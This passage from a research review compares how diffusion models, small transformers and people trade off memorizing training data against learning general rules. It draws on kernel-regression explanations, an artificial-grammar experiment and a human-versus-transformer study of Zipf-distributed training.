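Favero and colleagues explain the proportionality with kernel regression, where components with smaller eigenvalues take longer to learn. When there is little noise, the memorizing solution differs from the general one mainly in a small region around each training image, where it pulls the noisy image toward that training image. Each region contains 1/n of the training data, so the corresponding components have eigenvalues proportional to 1/n and take time at least proportional to n to learn. The eigenvalues of the general solution's components don't depend on n.

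Memorization time still grew in proportion to n when both groups used the whole dataset at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had trained on each of its images equally often. Larger datasets therefore take longer to memorize, and not just because the network trains on each image less often.

The cause could be the same as in Nguyen and Reddy's classification task, where a larger pool slows memorization because each item is the target less often. Even when a step uses the whole dataset, each image contributes only 1/n of the gradient, which is also its average share with small batches. However, memorization time grew as K^0.7 in the classification task and in direct proportion to n here.

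### Where the comparison with transformers fails

The diffusion results are evidence that the two solutions are learned at different speeds, but not that they compete. In the classification task, memorizing a small pool prevents the network from ever learning to copy, but nothing suggests that memorizing early stops a diffusion model from learning the general solution. Nobody has shown that the two solutions use separate circuits in diffusion models, either. The results fit Turnbull and Simon's view of generalization as unfinished memorization at least as well as they fit competition between two solutions. Bonnaire and colleagues also found the two learning times in a random-feature network, the type that Turnbull and Simon used.

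A small dataset can also prevent generalization, regardless of learning speed, because it contains too little information about what to generate. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from an artificial grammar whose rules are arranged in levels. In their theory, learning the rules up to level ℓ takes about v·m^(ℓ+1) training strings, where v is the number of symbols and m is the number of ways to expand each symbol.

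For example, with v = 16 and m = 3, the first two levels require about 430 strings, the third about 1,300 and the fifth about 11,700. A network trained on 1,024 strings learned the first two levels before it began to memorize. The strings it generated followed the deepest rules only once it was copying them from the training set. More training time would not have helped. Nguyen and Reddy's network doesn't have this problem, because it can learn to copy a label without learning how the items are distributed.

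Finally, generalization means something different for diffusion models. They generalize by producing new images of the kind they were trained on, without having to work out a new task from examples in their input.

### People and transformers on the same task

*Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) compared in-context learning and memorization in 530 people and in small transformers. Each person saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with a picture in the center. During training, the central picture also appeared in the ring, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that copy. People could discover this rule or memorize the digit for each picture. Nobody told them the rule, but they received feedback after every answer.

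The researchers varied how often pictures repeated, using Zipf's law with an exponent α. For people, all 150 training trials had different central pictures at α = 0, while a single picture was central in 139 trials at α = 4. Two tests without feedback followed training. One used novel pictures and required the rule, and the other used familiar pictures with no match in the ring and required memory. Chance accuracy was about 10%.

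| Training | People, novel pictures | People, memory | Transformers, novel items | Transformers, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse (α = 0) | 86% | 7% | Nearly 100% | Chance |
| Repetitive (α = 4) | 17% | 97% | Near chance | Nearly 100% |

Transformers and people both switched strategy at around α = 1. At that value, some transformers learned the rule and others memorized, but none did both well. When half the trials had diverse pictures and the other half followed α = 2, about 62% of transformers and 34% of people learned both strategies.

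The study measured which strategy people ended up with, not how fast they learned each one, so it doesn't test the explanation based on learning speeds. In the diverse condition, the strategies didn't compete in people, because each central picture appeared only once and memorizing it could not help on a later trial. The transformers, by contrast, saw the same items many times and could have memorized them.

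An experiment on training order tests more directly whether learning one solution first affects learning the other. Two groups of 50 people saw the same mixture of trials, one with the diverse half first and the other with the repetitive half first. The group that started with diverse trials did better on novel pictures and about equally well on memory. Early memorization seems to have made the rule harder to discover, though people who were already answering correctly from memory may instead have stopped looking for one.

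Transformers did not benefit from either order. They learned the strategy that suited the first half, then lost it as they learned the one that suited the second. Their difference from people may come partly from the amount of training, since people had only 120 trials to overwrite what they had learned, while the transformers trained for thousands of steps.
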